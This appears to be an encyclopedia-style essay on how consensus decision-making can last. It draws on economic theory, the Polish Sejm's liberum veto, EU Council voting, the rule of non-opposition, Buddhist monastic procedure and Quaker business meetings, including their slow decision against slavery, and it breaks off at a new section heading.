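# Durable consensus institutions: Quaker meetings, Swiss concordance and Japanese ringi

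## Why lasting consensus is a puzzle

Consensus decision-making means settling a group's business without outvoting anyone, but the exact rule varies between groups. Under unanimity, the strictest version, a proposal passes only if every member actively approves it. Many groups that say they use consensus let a proposal pass as long as nobody openly objects. Scholars have generally assumed that this looser rule also lets any single member block a decision, but Krick (2017) disputes this in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*. If every member does hold that power, theory predicts that the group will stall, yet some groups have decided by consensus for generations.

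The Quakers, a Christian movement that began in seventeenth-century England, make decisions in meetings without voting. A clerk listens to the discussion, judges whether the meeting has reached unity, and drafts a minute for those present to accept.

Switzerland's government is the Federal Council, seven ministers of equal rank from the main parties. Concordance is the practice of sharing government among those parties and seeking compromise, with a majority vote if they can't agree.

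In ringi, Japanese companies and ministries circulate a written proposal for approval by each office concerned, up to the person with authority. Informal talks, called nemawashi, usually come first.

The same puzzle arises for a composite agent, a single decision-maker whose choices result from interactions among parts (subagents) that have their own goals.

### Two costs of deciding together

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the standard case against requiring everyone's agreement. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a self-interested person who weighs two costs when choosing a decision rule in advance, without knowing which side of future disputes he will be on.

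The external cost is the loss a member suffers when others decide against that member's interest. Buchanan and Tullock start from an extreme rule under which any one resident can order the city to repair a street and everyone who pays property tax shares the bill. Each resident gets most of the benefit of the repairs he orders but pays only a small part of the bill, so the city spends far too much on roads. Fewer orders go through if two residents must agree, and fewer still if three must. The expected external cost keeps falling as the required number rises, and it reaches zero when everyone must consent, because nobody willingly approves a decision that harms him.

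The decision cost is the time, effort and missed opportunities involved in reaching a decision, and it rises with *k*, the number of people who must agree. If *C*(*k*) is the external cost and *D*(*k*) is the decision cost, a rational chooser picks the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). Buchanan and Tullock expect this number to be short of unanimity for most public business, but they see no reason why it should be a bare majority.

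The decision cost rises sharply as the required agreement nears unanimity because of the holdout problem. While a proposal needs only some of the members, anyone who asks too much for his support can be replaced. Once it needs all of them, each member can withhold his consent and try to take the whole gain from the agreement in return for it. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards to go to the stubborn. They thought that in a group of any size the cost might approach infinity, if one counts the bargains that never happen.

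Their example in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, comes from town planning. Some municipalities let the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer there needs the consent of the other 80 per cent, and an owner who turns down fair compensation risks having too few neighbours join his protest. If the requirement were 100 per cent, that risk would disappear, and the last owner to sign could hold out for everything the project is worth.

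These arguments about how rational people would bargain have little data behind them, and the two chapters do not quite agree. The earlier chapter calls agreement under unanimity "almost impossible" in normal circumstances. The later one argues that rational bargainers, however many there are, eventually agree because the unclaimed gain gives them all a reason to keep talking; the harm is the effort they waste before then. The later version seems sounder. It also allows for a body that decides by consensus and is merely slow, especially since Buchanan and Tullock concede in a note that decision costs matter less to people who enjoy the discussion.

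In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always insist on unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort. Elsewhere they accept that people may put up with very long and difficult bargaining where a collective decision could strip them of their property. They also expected bargaining to be easier among similar people, who know each other's tastes and have less reason to be stubborn. In a community with sharp internal differences, they thought, near-unanimity would take too much bargaining, but members would be too afraid of one another to accept anything less. Sweden was their example of a fairly homogeneous country, and they grouped Switzerland with India and the United States as less homogeneous ones. If concordance really does give each party a veto, the Swiss have kept up a practice that Buchanan and Tullock thought too difficult for a country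 like theirs.

### How badly unanimity has worked in practice

The best-known disaster is the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, the Sejm. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy could end its session and void every law the session had passed, a right known as the liberum veto. About 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation, 32 because of the veto. A deputy could use his veto to hold out for better terms or sell it to outsiders. Of the 28 sessions that broke up between 1697 and 1763, historians attribute 11 to Russia and seven each to Prussia and France.

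Dalibor Roháč, in *It is by unrule that Poland stands* (2008), argues that accounts of Poland's collapse give the veto too much prominence, and that unanimity was in some respects the best rule available in a society so divided by religion. This is consistent with Buchanan and Tullock, who also thought a divided community would refuse anything weaker than unanimity, but the Sejm was still paralysed.

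Evidence from the European Union is less dramatic but better. Schulz and König's *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000) measured how long the Council, where the member governments sit, took to decide every proposal for binding EU legislation between 1984 and 1994. Decisions were faster where a qualified majority was enough. To explain this, Schulz and König imagine seven governments in a row, ordered by how much integration they want. Under unanimity, no existing policy between the first government and the seventh can change, because any move makes at least one of them worse off. If five votes suffice, only policies between the third government and the fifth are stuck. Golub (2007) later found serious faults in the methods of four studies of EU decision speed, fitted a more suitable statistical model, and still concluded that majority voting had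 sped up the most important kinds of law.

So unanimity slows a body down, but the EU's history suggests that it need not stop one. From 1966 an informal understanding, the Luxembourg compromise, kept the Council deciding by unanimity in most cases, even where the treaties allowed a majority vote. Schulz and König date its effective end to 1987, yet they report that the number of legal acts the EU adopted each year rose from under 300 in the mid-1970s to more than 500 in the mid-1980s. Many of those acts were presumably routine, but the Sejm never managed a comparable output.

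One reason for such different outcomes may be that unanimous bodies fail suddenly. Georges Romme simulated one on a computer in *Unanimity Rule and Organizational Decision Making* (2004). The simulated organisation recovered even from severe shocks while the pressure to make decisions stayed below a critical level, but close to that level a small change could make the decision process collapse. Large groups were more likely to exceed it, and Romme concluded that a big organisation can sustain unanimity only by splitting into small units within a hierarchy. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but this one is a reason to be cautious about judging a consensus body's durability by its record in quiet times.

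### A small model of blocking

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of how much a voting rule by itself limits a group's ability to act. He called it the power of a collectivity to act, and defined it as the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that lead to action. In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, Leech (2002) explains that a simple majority rule gives a share of one half, while unanimity among *n* members gives 1/2ⁿ, since only one combination has everyone voting yes. For seven members that is one in 128. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) applied the measure to the United Nations Security Council and found that its original rules had nearly immobilised it. He added that such an analysis cannot predict behaviour, though it is a useful input to a prediction. It treats yes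 and no as equally likely because members have a right to vote either way, whatever their inclinations.

A toy model can put some behaviour back in. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no published study stands behind it. Suppose each of *n* members disagrees with a proposal with probability *d*, and a member who disagrees goes on to block it, that is, to veto it, with probability *b*. Each member then stops the proposal with probability *db* and lets it through with probability 1 − *db*. If the members act independently, the proposal passes with probability

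(1 − *db*)ⁿ.

Coleman's figure for unanimity is the special case in which *d* is one half and every dissenter blocks.

In a group of seven with *d* = 0.3, the chance of passing a proposal is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, if every dissenter blocks. If only one dissenter in ten blocks, it is 0.97⁷, or about 81%. A simple majority vote would pass the proposal about 87% of the time if all seven voted according to their views. A group can therefore give every member a veto and still pass nearly as many proposals as it would by majority vote, provided that dissenters rarely block.

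The chance of passing a proposal falls quickly as the group grows. If one dissenter in ten blocks, it is about 54% with 20 members and about 5% with 100. To pass even half its proposals, a group of seven needs a *db* of no more than roughly 0.09, and a group of 100 needs one below 0.01.

The model's assumption of independence is poor because members influence one another, and the error can run either way. People who tend to share opinions will agree unanimously more often than the formula implies. If all seven always thought alike, the chance of unanimity would be 70% rather than 8%. On the other hand, one open objection may encourage others to voice theirs. A clerk or section chief who meets resistance can revise a proposal and bring it back, whereas the formula assumes each proposal is considered only once. The model also omits Buchanan and Tullock's holdout, who likes the proposal but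 blocks it to get a better deal.

It is still useful for sorting explanations of lasting consensus. Some work by lowering *d*. Members who share values start out disagreeing less, and negotiation before the formal decision removes disagreements or the proposals that provoke them. Others work by lowering *b*. When little is at stake, a dissenter has little reason to block a decision. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argued that the way to make holdouts' hard bargaining unprofitable is to shrink the gain they are bargaining over. Norms against blocking instead deter objections through social disapproval. Krick describes how a group may meet a sudden late objection with contempt.

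The sorting is rough, since a dissenter may simply learn from a round of private talks that he is alone, which lowers *b* but leaves *d* unchanged if nobody changes their mind. A harder problem is that only the product *db* enters the formula, so a group in which 3% disagree and all of them block passes as many proposals as a group in which 30% disagree and one in ten of them blocks. A record of decisions therefore doesn't show whether most members agree or most dissenters keep quiet. Anyone who wants to know which is true of a Quaker meeting or a Swiss cabinet has to find out what the dissenters did.

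### What would count as a counterexample

An institution counts against the prediction that consensus stalls only if it meets three conditions. The practice must have lasted for generations, long enough to outlive its founders and their enthusiasm. Its decisions must matter to its members, because otherwise nobody has a reason to hold out. And objections must sometimes stop proposals. If they never do, *b* is effectively zero, the members have no real veto, and Buchanan and Tullock's argument does not apply.

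The Sejm shows why longevity is not enough. Its veto lasted more than a century, until the constitution of 1791, and objections did stop proposals. But the Sejm fails the second condition, because only one session in the three decades up to 1763 passed any legislation.

Institutions that meet all three conditions would prove that consensus can last, but not how often it does. Inferring that from the survivors alone would be survivorship bias. Groups that tried to decide by consensus and then broke up or switched to voting are hard to find and seldom leave good records. Three surviving institutions could be the result of four attempts or three thousand, and we could not tell which by studying only the survivors. The bias also affects explanations of why they survived. If every lasting consensus body had a strong norm against blocking, that would suggest the norm helps, but the bodies that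 collapsed may have had one too.

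## Consensus as the absence of opposition

In the looser kind of consensus, a proposal passes unless someone openly objects. The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino, who examines this rule in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* (2014), calls it the rule of non-opposition or "apparent consensus". Krick lists several other names for it, including "sounding out" and "tacit consent". Researchers in different fields kept coming across the practice and giving it new names.

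### From discussion to decision

Urfalino described the usual sequence in an interview with the political scientist Stéphanie Novak, *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives*. A committee discusses a matter until one member, usually someone with authority such as the chair, speaks a little more solemnly and proposes what he takes to be the result of the discussion. A few people may say they approve. If the rest say nothing, the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone objects, however discreetly, the proposal is dropped and the discussion resumes until someone makes another. If every proposal meets an objection, the group decides nothing and has to meet again.

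*Between "Apparent Unanimity" and Majority Vote* (Pritzlaff-Scheele, 2017) analyses recordings of German committees that work in this way. In one meeting, two members disagreed about whether to pass a newly discovered problem to a local committee or have their own committee act on it. After about seven minutes, a third member suggested doing both. Several people accepted the idea, but for another 22 minutes members proposed slight variations on it, differing over details such as whether to write an official letter or make some phone calls. Then the chair said "I take it we all agree on that", and nobody disagreed.

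Urfalino identifies four features that distinguish decision by non-opposition from voting. First, every decision rule needs a way to end discussion. A vote does this with a count, whereas under non-opposition the group stops when it sees that no one has objected. Second, options in a vote usually compete with one another, while under non-opposition the group rejects one proposal before it considers the next. Third, voters say whether they approve, but members who stay silent only consent. Urfalino compares them to doctors who want to switch off a ventilator, who must obtain consent, meaning that nobody opposes it, but do not need anyone's approval. Finally, the group can decide without learning how its members' preferences are distributed, although in a small committee some people may mistake their guesses for knowledge.

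The stop matters because a discussion can also end without one. Urfalino's example is the founding of the New Anticapitalist Party in France, which his student Mathieu Brier observed. Debates there ended at a time limit, with no vote and no unopposed proposal. Members who thought their idea had attracted some interest, and who had learned from the debate whom they could rely on, then tried to organise it, perhaps as a demonstration. Sometimes others contested it. Urfalino does not count this as a collective decision, since nothing obliged the members to regard the resulting action as the group's own.

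### What silence can mean

The proverb that silence gives consent covers several different states of mind. A silent member may support the proposal and see no need to say so, or support it with reservations. He may have no idea what the group ought to do, or may be leaving the judgment to colleagues who know more. He may even oppose the proposal but have no argument that the others would accept as valid, as when an expert distrusts a result but can't say what is wrong with it. Urfalino counts all of these as consent.

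Krick likewise finds that decisions without a vote can rest on anything from full, informed agreement to the support of a bare majority or, in extreme cases, the will of one dominant member. Some chairs treat mumbling and frowning as an objection, while others accept only a well-argued one. The chair's discretion lends some support to Krick's doubts about the individual veto.

A group with undecided members can act much more often if it requires only the absence of opposition instead of active approval, even if every opponent speaks up. Suppose that each member of the toy model's group of seven has a 0.3 probability of opposing a proposal and a 0.2 probability of being undecided. Under the unanimity rule, undecided members who withhold approval stop the proposal just as opponents do, so it passes with probability 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. Under non-opposition, undecided members let it through,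 so the probability returns to the model's 8%.

### A practice that observers miss

The political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff studied how the Free Democratic party in one Swiss canton made decisions around 1970. For a year they attended nearly all of its meetings and classified what they saw using a detailed scheme. By Urfalino's account, they recorded about 200 decisions, and about a third fitted none of the modes they had expected. They classed these as "miscellaneous" until they realised that the decisions had something in common. *Decision by Interpretation* (1980) names this mode after the member who interprets the discussion and states what the group has decided.

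Their book of the same year, *A Theory of Political Decision Modes*, sets this mode beside majority vote, amicable agreement and non-decision. Steiner and Dorff thought it would also describe the British cabinet, a Quaker meeting and a village meeting in Sudan. The share of one third comes from a single party, whose members presumably already agreed on much, so it does not indicate how common the practice is elsewhere. It does show how easily trained observers can overlook this mode, even when they are in the room with a list of decision modes.

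Urfalino thinks Steiner and Dorff overemphasized the practice's informality. He considers the practice a rule like any other, because participants know what effect their silence has and act accordingly. In *Sociologie de la décision et de la délibération* (2005), a summary of his seminar, he had already objected to the usual label, "unanimity", because it suggests a vote when all that has happened is that nobody opposed a summing-up.

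People who use the rule often mislabel it as well. From 1978 until 2000, members of the French commission that authorises medicines for sale described their method as unanimity, but in Urfalino's analysis they were practising non-opposition. In a laboratory experiment, Pritzlaff-Scheele told 50 groups, mostly of five people, to agree unanimously on three questions about financial regulation within eight minutes. In 62% of the groups, participants openly switched to a majority vote on at least one question but still presented the whole package as unanimous.

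Pritzlaff-Scheele infers that the real committees she filmed were probably also concealing a majority and a minority. That is possible, but her experiment supports it only weakly, because the participants had no chair, had little time and would not have to work together afterwards. It is safer to conclude that what a group calls its procedure is poor evidence of how it decides.

| Rule | What counts as yes | Who can stop a proposal | What the group records |
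|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Active approval by every member | Any member, by objecting or simply withholding approval | That all members approved |
| Non-opposition | Silence once someone has put the proposal | Any member who openly objects, if the others treat it as an objection | The decision, without a count |
| Simple majority | A vote in favour | Enough members to deny it a majority | The numbers for and against, and sometimes the names |

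Official terms do not always match these rows. The European Council, the summit of the EU's national leaders, formally decides some matters by unanimity, but EU Monitor's *European Council decides by unanimity* explains that a state may abstain without blocking the decision. This puts the procedure closer to non-opposition.

### The EU Council: silence without a veto

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt laws, looks like a clear example of non-opposition. Most laws need only a qualified majority. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), this now means at least 55% of the member states, and any blocking minority must include at least four. A population requirement also applies. Yet ministers rarely hold a formal vote. The government holding the rotating presidency puts forward a proposal and declares it passed if nobody objects.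 *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak, 2011) reports that about 80% of the decisions open to a qualified majority between 1993 and 2011 passed without recorded opposition.

Novak argues that this was not unanimity. She drew on 45 interviews with Council members, held between 2006 and 2008. They told her that each presidency wanted to pass as many laws as possible, so it aimed for a qualified majority and stopped negotiating soon after it had one. During meetings, everyone privately worked out whether there were enough opponents to block a proposal. If there were not, it would pass whatever the opponents said.

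Ministers had reasons to keep quiet at each stage. While bargaining continued, a minister who openly backed a proposal gave the presidency no reason to offer him anything, and one who firmly rejected it encouraged the presidency to seek a majority without him. Once the outcome was certain, objecting would only draw attention to his defeat. The Council has published its votes since 1993, so journalists, lobbies and voters would hear of it, and some governments told their delegations not to publicise losses. In *The Silence of Ministers* (2013), Novak describes this as blame avoidance by ministers who expect voters at home to fault them for failing to defend the national interest.

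So the Council fails the test for non-opposition, although its meetings look just like Urfalino's sequence. Under the rule of non-opposition, an objection reopens the discussion, but a minister in the Council with too few allies knows before he decides whether to speak that his objection would change nothing. Urfalino agrees with Novak that the Council is applying the qualified-majority rule without voting. Novak allows for two informal exceptions: presidencies avoid isolating a large state against its will, and they may delay a law that threatens some state's vital interests.

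More recent figures depend heavily on how one counts abstentions. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, examined more than 1,300 public votes between the Lisbon Treaty's entry into force in 2009 and September 2023. No state voted against in almost 83% of the votes, but every state voted in favour in only 64%. The lower figure measures agreement better, because the qualified majority is a share of all the states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

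*Enduring consensus* (Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah, 2020) counts abstention as opposition. By this measure, 43% of the acts adopted in 2018 and 47.5% of those adopted in 2019 were contested by at least one state. This was partly due to Brexit, since the United Kingdom had begun to abstain alone. Without the acts that only the UK contested, the figures are 35% and 28%.

The consultancy EUmatrix has since found less agreement. Its analysis of over 1,700 decisions up to March 2025, *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, puts the share of unanimous decisions at over 70% in 2020–22, during the pandemic and the first phase of the war in Ukraine, and below 60% by 2025. A follow-up with data for the whole of 2025, *EU Council* (2026), again describes a trend towards fewer unanimous decisions, with Hungary the main dissenter. EUmatrix doesn't define "unanimous", so one can't compare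 its percentages directly with the others, but the old figure of 80% is clearly no longer a good estimate of how often all the states agree.

Researchers also disagree about what the unopposed decisions show. Von Ondarza and Stürzer think governments can usually all accept the final compromise and dislike outvoting larger groups, and note that four or more states rarely lose a vote together. Novak's interviewees described losers who went along with the majority. The voting record fits both accounts because it does not distinguish ministers who gave up from those who were satisfied. It also has large gaps. The Council publishes no information about laws it rejected, and Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, note that most votes on its negotiating positions remain unpublished.

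Interviews come closer to answering the question, but they show only that some losers keep quiet, not how many. The accounts also conflict. Novak and colleagues quote one person who said in 2007 that a presidency always seeks a large majority, to avoid too much bitterness. That is hard to reconcile with a presidency that stops at the minimum majority, unless practice varied with the issue or the states involved.

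### Buddhist monastic procedure: silence by the book

The early Buddhist monastic code, the Vinaya, explicitly treats silence as assent. When a community of monks ordains a new member, a competent monk puts a motion to the assembly and then announces the proposal three times. Each time, he asks those who approve to remain silent and those who disapprove to speak. If nobody speaks, he declares that the community has agreed and gives its silence as the reason. Some lesser matters require only one announcement after the motion.

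Here, unlike in the committees that Urfalino studied, the proposal comes at the start and need not emerge from a discussion. Misunderstanding is also much less likely, because a monk has heard in advance exactly what his silence will mean, whereas a committee member may not realise that the chair's last remark has become a decision. The code also makes it easy to object. In the Mahavagga, one of its main books, the protest of a monk in good standing counts even if he tells only the monk next to him.

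The case is hard to classify because the Vinaya requires a united community, which resembles unanimity. All the monks within a marked boundary must attend, or send their consent if they are ill. But the procedure meets the definition of non-opposition because a monk who attends never has to declare his approval. As a fallback, the code provides for a majority vote with tally sticks in certain disputes that the monks cannot settle otherwise. The rules do not show how often anyone objected. At an ordination that everyone expected to go ahead, the three announcements may have been mostly ceremony.

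### Unequal influence

Unlike a majority vote with one vote each, non-opposition gives some members more weight than others, and many people who use it consider that a merit. Some experts on the French medicines commission told Urfalino they were content to have less say over a drug than a colleague who specialised in the disease. He cites a similar argument from societies that practise the palaver, a public discussion that ends without a vote. Their members complain that voting would give a young greenhorn as much weight as a wise elder. Urfalino's seminar summary connects this attitude to participants' view of themselves as parts of a whole, rather than as individuals whose opinions must be added up.

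The order of proposals creates a further inequality. Suppose seven committee members would each accept any of three budgets, but five of them like the second one best. If the chair proposes the first budget and nobody objects, the committee adopts it, even though the second would have won a vote among the three. Whoever makes the first acceptable proposal therefore has considerable power, and in Urfalino's sequence that person usually already has authority.

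A chair can also gain from how he calls the vote. At a university faculty meeting that Pritzlaff-Scheele recorded, members disagreed over whether an agreement with a new graduate school should oblige newly appointed professors to teach there. The chair opposed such a clause. When he judged the board ready to decide, he asked only for votes against and abstentions, saw none, and announced that the agreement had passed unanimously. Members who wanted the clause would have had to raise their hands against the whole agreement, in front of the colleague who had just argued with them.

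Silence also allows members to defer to others. Urfalino regards this as useful in some situations and harmful in others. It works well when the people who speak know more about the matter. But if most members defer on everything, the three or four who talk may be making the decisions for a committee of twenty.

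## Quaker meetings: unity without a vote

Steiner and Dorff expected decision by interpretation to describe a Quaker meeting, and it broadly does. But Quakers have written rules about how the clerk should interpret a discussion and what silence means, and they have been developing the method for more than 300 years. In *A Cognitive Science Analysis of the Quaker Business Method*, Cheng (2019) roughly estimates that local and area meetings in Britain alone hold about 7,000 business meetings a year.

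Quakers call themselves Friends and their congregations meetings. Neighbouring congregations belong to an area meeting, and a regional or national body is called a yearly meeting, after the annual gathering where it does its business. Meetings at all these levels make decisions in much the same way.

### From silence to minute

Britain Yearly Meeting's *General counsel on church affairs* sets out the British procedure. The meeting opens with silence, and members treat the business that follows as a continuation of worship. The clerk introduces each item with enough background to start the discussion. People speak one at a time, usually standing, and address the whole meeting rather than each other. They leave a pause after each contribution. Nobody should repeat a point or arrive determined to push a plan through.

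The clerk tries to judge the "sense of the meeting", the direction the group as a whole is taking. When it seems clear, the clerk drafts a minute while the others wait quietly, then reads it out. Friends may ask for changes, and the text remains a draft until they accept it. They agree on the wording before the meeting ends, because different people might attend the next one.

A clerk should keep his own views to himself, and someone else should take his place if he is deeply involved in the matter. The meeting decides whether the minute is right. Under New York Yearly Meeting's *General Business Procedures*, any member may offer a substitute for the clerk's version. Like Urfalino's committee chairs, the clerk still has a good deal of influence, since he prepares the agenda, chooses when to test for agreement and writes the first draft.

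The procedure is stricter than non-opposition in that members must accept a minute deliberately. Britain Yearly Meeting warns clerks that silence does not necessarily mean consent, and asks them to give earlier opponents time to say whether they can now unite with the minute. But nobody polls the members one by one, as a true unanimity rule would require. Some murmur "Hope so", a customary reply that Cheng lists among the ways of responding to a draft.

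If the meeting can't unite on a minute, New York Friends keep the old policy and drop or defer the subject. Sheeran (1983) quotes an example from the Quaker writer Elton Trueblood in *Beyond Majority Rule*. A meeting's burial ground was full. Some members wanted to enlarge it so that every family could have a place, while others objected that this would take land from the adjacent school playground. Many felt too strongly to discuss it calmly, so the clerk made no minute and let the matter rest for a month. Six months passed before the meeting agreed on a small enlargement for existing members that spared the playground, and on other arrangements for the future.

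Trueblood reports that members thought this was the best plan, not a weak compromise. The case is an example of an objection stopping one proposal and a different one succeeding later, but he chose it to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often such disputes end well.

### Unity and consensus

Britain Yearly Meeting says its method differs from secular consensus because Friends believe people can recognise God's will through silent waiting. Members of an ordinary committee may bargain until enough of them are satisfied. Friends see themselves as searching together for what God wants of the group, so in principle neither a member's preferences nor the number of people who share them should decide the matter. Jurors similarly have to determine whether the defendant committed the crime, whatever verdict they would prefer. Britain Yearly Meeting also objects that voting would emphasise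 divisions.

Unity, in this sense, is a shared confidence that the group has found its way forward. Gwynedd Meeting's *Clerking a Quaker Business Session*, a guide by Patricia McBee (1996, last revised March 2026), requires only that Friends be at ease with the decision, even if some would have preferred another. Montreal Quakers hold that the Spirit may even move an individual in a very different direction from the group.

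Not all Friends assume that God has one answer in mind. The Montreal meeting uses the deliberately silly example of choosing a rug to explain that God has not chosen an orange one and that buying a red one does not make anyone a bad Quaker. The aim there is to find one of several "loving" outcomes. Quakers NZ's *Decision making* adds that a meeting can be mistaken and may later change course.

This belief makes it harder for a member to withhold consent in order to win a concession, the problem that worried Buchanan and Tullock. A Friend who offered to support the larger burial ground if the meeting repaved his drive would have discredited his own objection.

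It also creates a difficulty, because the group has no outside test of what God wants. A clerk can take a stubborn objection as a sign that the meeting should slow down, or as one person's failure to listen. The theology allows either reading, so much depends on who judges the objection.

### What a dissenter can do

A Friend who disagrees can argue against the proposal and then accept the minute. He can also stand aside, stating his disagreement but letting the decision go ahead. In Montreal's example, most of the meeting feels led to help a refugee family, but one member thinks the group should volunteer at a homeless shelter. He stands aside if he recognises where nearly everyone else is being led and feels no need to keep objecting.

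According to Quakers in Scotland, when someone cannot unite with a minute on an important topic, the clerk asks whether that person will let the business proceed anyway. The Friend may agree, agree on condition that the minutes record the dissent, or continue to oppose. In the last case, the clerk may conclude that the meeting is "not of one mind" and postpone the matter. Cheng treats recording dissent as an American custom that British Friends do not share, but Scottish meetings belong to Britain Yearly Meeting, so the difference can't be that clear.

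Quakers call continued opposition "standing in the way." It is the nearest thing they have to a veto, but the meeting judges the objection. If one person in a group of 30 cannot unite and the Montreal meeting has tried everything else, the clerk may ask whether anyone sees enough spiritual weight in the objection to hold up the decision. If nobody does, the meeting considers itself united and goes ahead. It may also discount an objector who comes with a closed mind or selfish motives. Montreal Friends say all this should be a last resort and quite rare.

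Other meetings handle objections differently. The Scottish account mentions postponement but no power to override. New Zealand Friends may accept a minute over opposition that "appears to lack substance", though very rarely and with extreme care. At Gwynedd, the clerk first asks the objectors whether their concern is grave enough to stop the meeting and whether the Spirit is leading them to do so. After a few minutes of silence, the clerk asks again. If the objectors persist, the meeting may look for another plan or set the matter aside. It proceeds despite their objection only "on the rarest of occasions", on the principle that the authority to act belongs to the body, not the individual.

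A single Friend can therefore make a meeting pause and reconsider, but whether his objection blocks the decision depends on the others. Krick's doubts about the individual veto apply well here. Sheeran found that a meeting's willingness to wait depended on how far the objection was a matter of principle, how urgent the business was, how many people objected, and how much the group respected them.

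The toy model shows roughly how much it matters that an objector needs another member's support. If each of 30 members has a 3% chance of standing in the way, a proposal passes about 40% of the time when any one of them can stop it, and about 77% of the time when it takes at least two. The model treats the second person as another independent objector. In Montreal, the second person need only think that the first one's concern deserves weight, so the real effect is probably smaller.

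### What two studies found

Michael Sheeran, a Jesuit priest studying politics at Princeton, observed Quaker business meetings around Philadelphia between 1973 and 1975 and interviewed about 150 members of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting. Part of his interest was practical, because the Jesuits had once used a very similar process and later lost the habit. He recalls in Friends Journal's *“Beyond Majority Rule,” Four Decades Later* (2026) that the order's founders spent Lent of 1539 using it to decide whether to form a religious order. Sheeran thinks the Jesuits lost the habit because of distance. A letter from Japan took three years, so the founders could no longer meet in one room, and their superior general took over the decisions. Quaker meetings, by contrast, were never more than a few days' journey apart.

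Jesuits and other Catholic communities tried to revive the process in the early 1970s and ran into constant trouble. Some members did not accept it, some mistrusted each other, and some could not put aside their own interests. Studies that look only at surviving institutions usually miss cases like these. They suggest that the procedure is not enough by itself, although it is hardly fair to compare groups in their first years with Quakers, who have three centuries of practice.

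Sheeran concluded that Quaker decision-making was almost the opposite of unanimous consent in the United States Senate or the United Nations, though fellow students had assumed he would find something similar. Senators use unanimous consent to pass uncontroversial business quickly, and governments at the UN use it to strike deals without going on record, much like Novak's ministers. Quakers expect a member to adopt the community's point of view in place of his own, and then to help make the decision work.

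That conclusion rests largely on what Friends told Sheeran, and a member who had simply given up might well claim to have come to see the community's side. He also learned that some Friends stay away from a meeting when they expect to be in the minority, in which case the minutes would still record unity.

Peter Cheng, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, worked mainly from written guidance, with some observation of his own. He broke the method into 33 "tools", such as pausing between speakers, and sorted them into nine groups. He then considered how each group would affect memory, bias, problem-solving and social pressure. Silence, for instance, slows hasty judgment but gives people time to forget what they heard. The rule against repetition hides the size of a majority, which makes it easier to disagree with the majority. But a clerk's authority may sway people, and the wish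 for unity may become an excuse for not challenging entrenched views.

Cheng counted more benefits than drawbacks and concluded that the method probably does more good than harm. He concedes that this count treats every item as equally important and that his written sources were favourable to the method. He also suggests that the method improved by a kind of evolution, as independent meetings tried variations and copied the ones that seemed to work. That is plausible, but the same process would preserve practices that members found pleasant, whether or not they led to good decisions.

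Neither Sheeran nor Cheng measured whether Quaker decisions turn out better than voted ones. Neither counted how often Friends stood aside, stood in the way or had their objections overridden. Without those counts, we can't tell how often Friends agreed with a decision and how often they only refrained from opposing it.

### The long road to a decision on slavery

In 1688 a few Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slavery that reached the yearly meeting at Burlington, New Jersey. According to Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting*, Friends there thought it was not "proper" to judge a matter that concerned so many other places. They shelved the protest, and members went on owning slaves.

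The yearly meeting had little patience with public critics of slaveholding. Benjamin Lay once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show Friends how poorly they clothed their slaves. He lost his membership in the 1730s because, according to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, he had published criticism of slave-owning Friends, not because anyone had shown it to be false.

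John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, had more success with a quieter approach. When he stayed with slaveholding Quakers in 1757, he embarrassed them by paying the slaves for their services. Tri-College Libraries date the turning point in the Quakers' public position to 1754, when Woolman published an essay against slavery and the yearly meeting issued an epistle on the subject.

The yearly meeting took up the matter again in 1758. Woolman's account, reprinted in Philadelphia Reflections' *John Woolman Reports on Yearly Meeting, 1758*, says the question was how to deal with members who bought slaves. Woolman warned the meeting that if Friends kept putting off their duty, God might answer them "by terrible things". Several slaveholders wanted a rule against future purchases only, while others argued for going further. Woolman recorded in his journal that in the end nobody publicly opposed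 the view that slaves had a right to liberty, though he doesn't say that everyone had come to share it.

The resulting minute urged Friends to free their slaves, and the meeting appointed a committee, including Woolman, to visit members and persuade them. Friends who bought or sold slaves could no longer help run the meeting's affairs, but those who already owned slaves could keep them for the time being. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* credits Woolman's speech with ending all "temporizing", but says results came slowly. American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* dates the next step to 1774, when the yearly meeting forbade members to buy or sell slaves and required owners to free them at the earliest opportunity. In 1776 the yearly meeting told local meetings to expel members who refused.

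The Germantown protest came seventy years before the 1758 minute, and a firm ban took another 18 years. A rule that keeps the old policy until everyone is ready to change it protects whoever benefits from that policy. Buchanan and Tullock's two costs apply to members of the deciding group, but here the delay did the most harm to enslaved people, who had no say in the meeting.

The Germantown protesters would probably have lost a vote in 1688, so voting might not have been quicker. Patient persuasion brought a community with many slaveholders to give up slavery nearly ninety years before the United States abolished it. But Lay's case shows a weakness in letting the meeting weigh objections. Friends expelled him while resisting a conclusion they later adopted. Britain Yearly Meeting acknowledges that Friends have often deferred to the meeting while keeping a conviction that the Society eventually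 accepted.

### Separation

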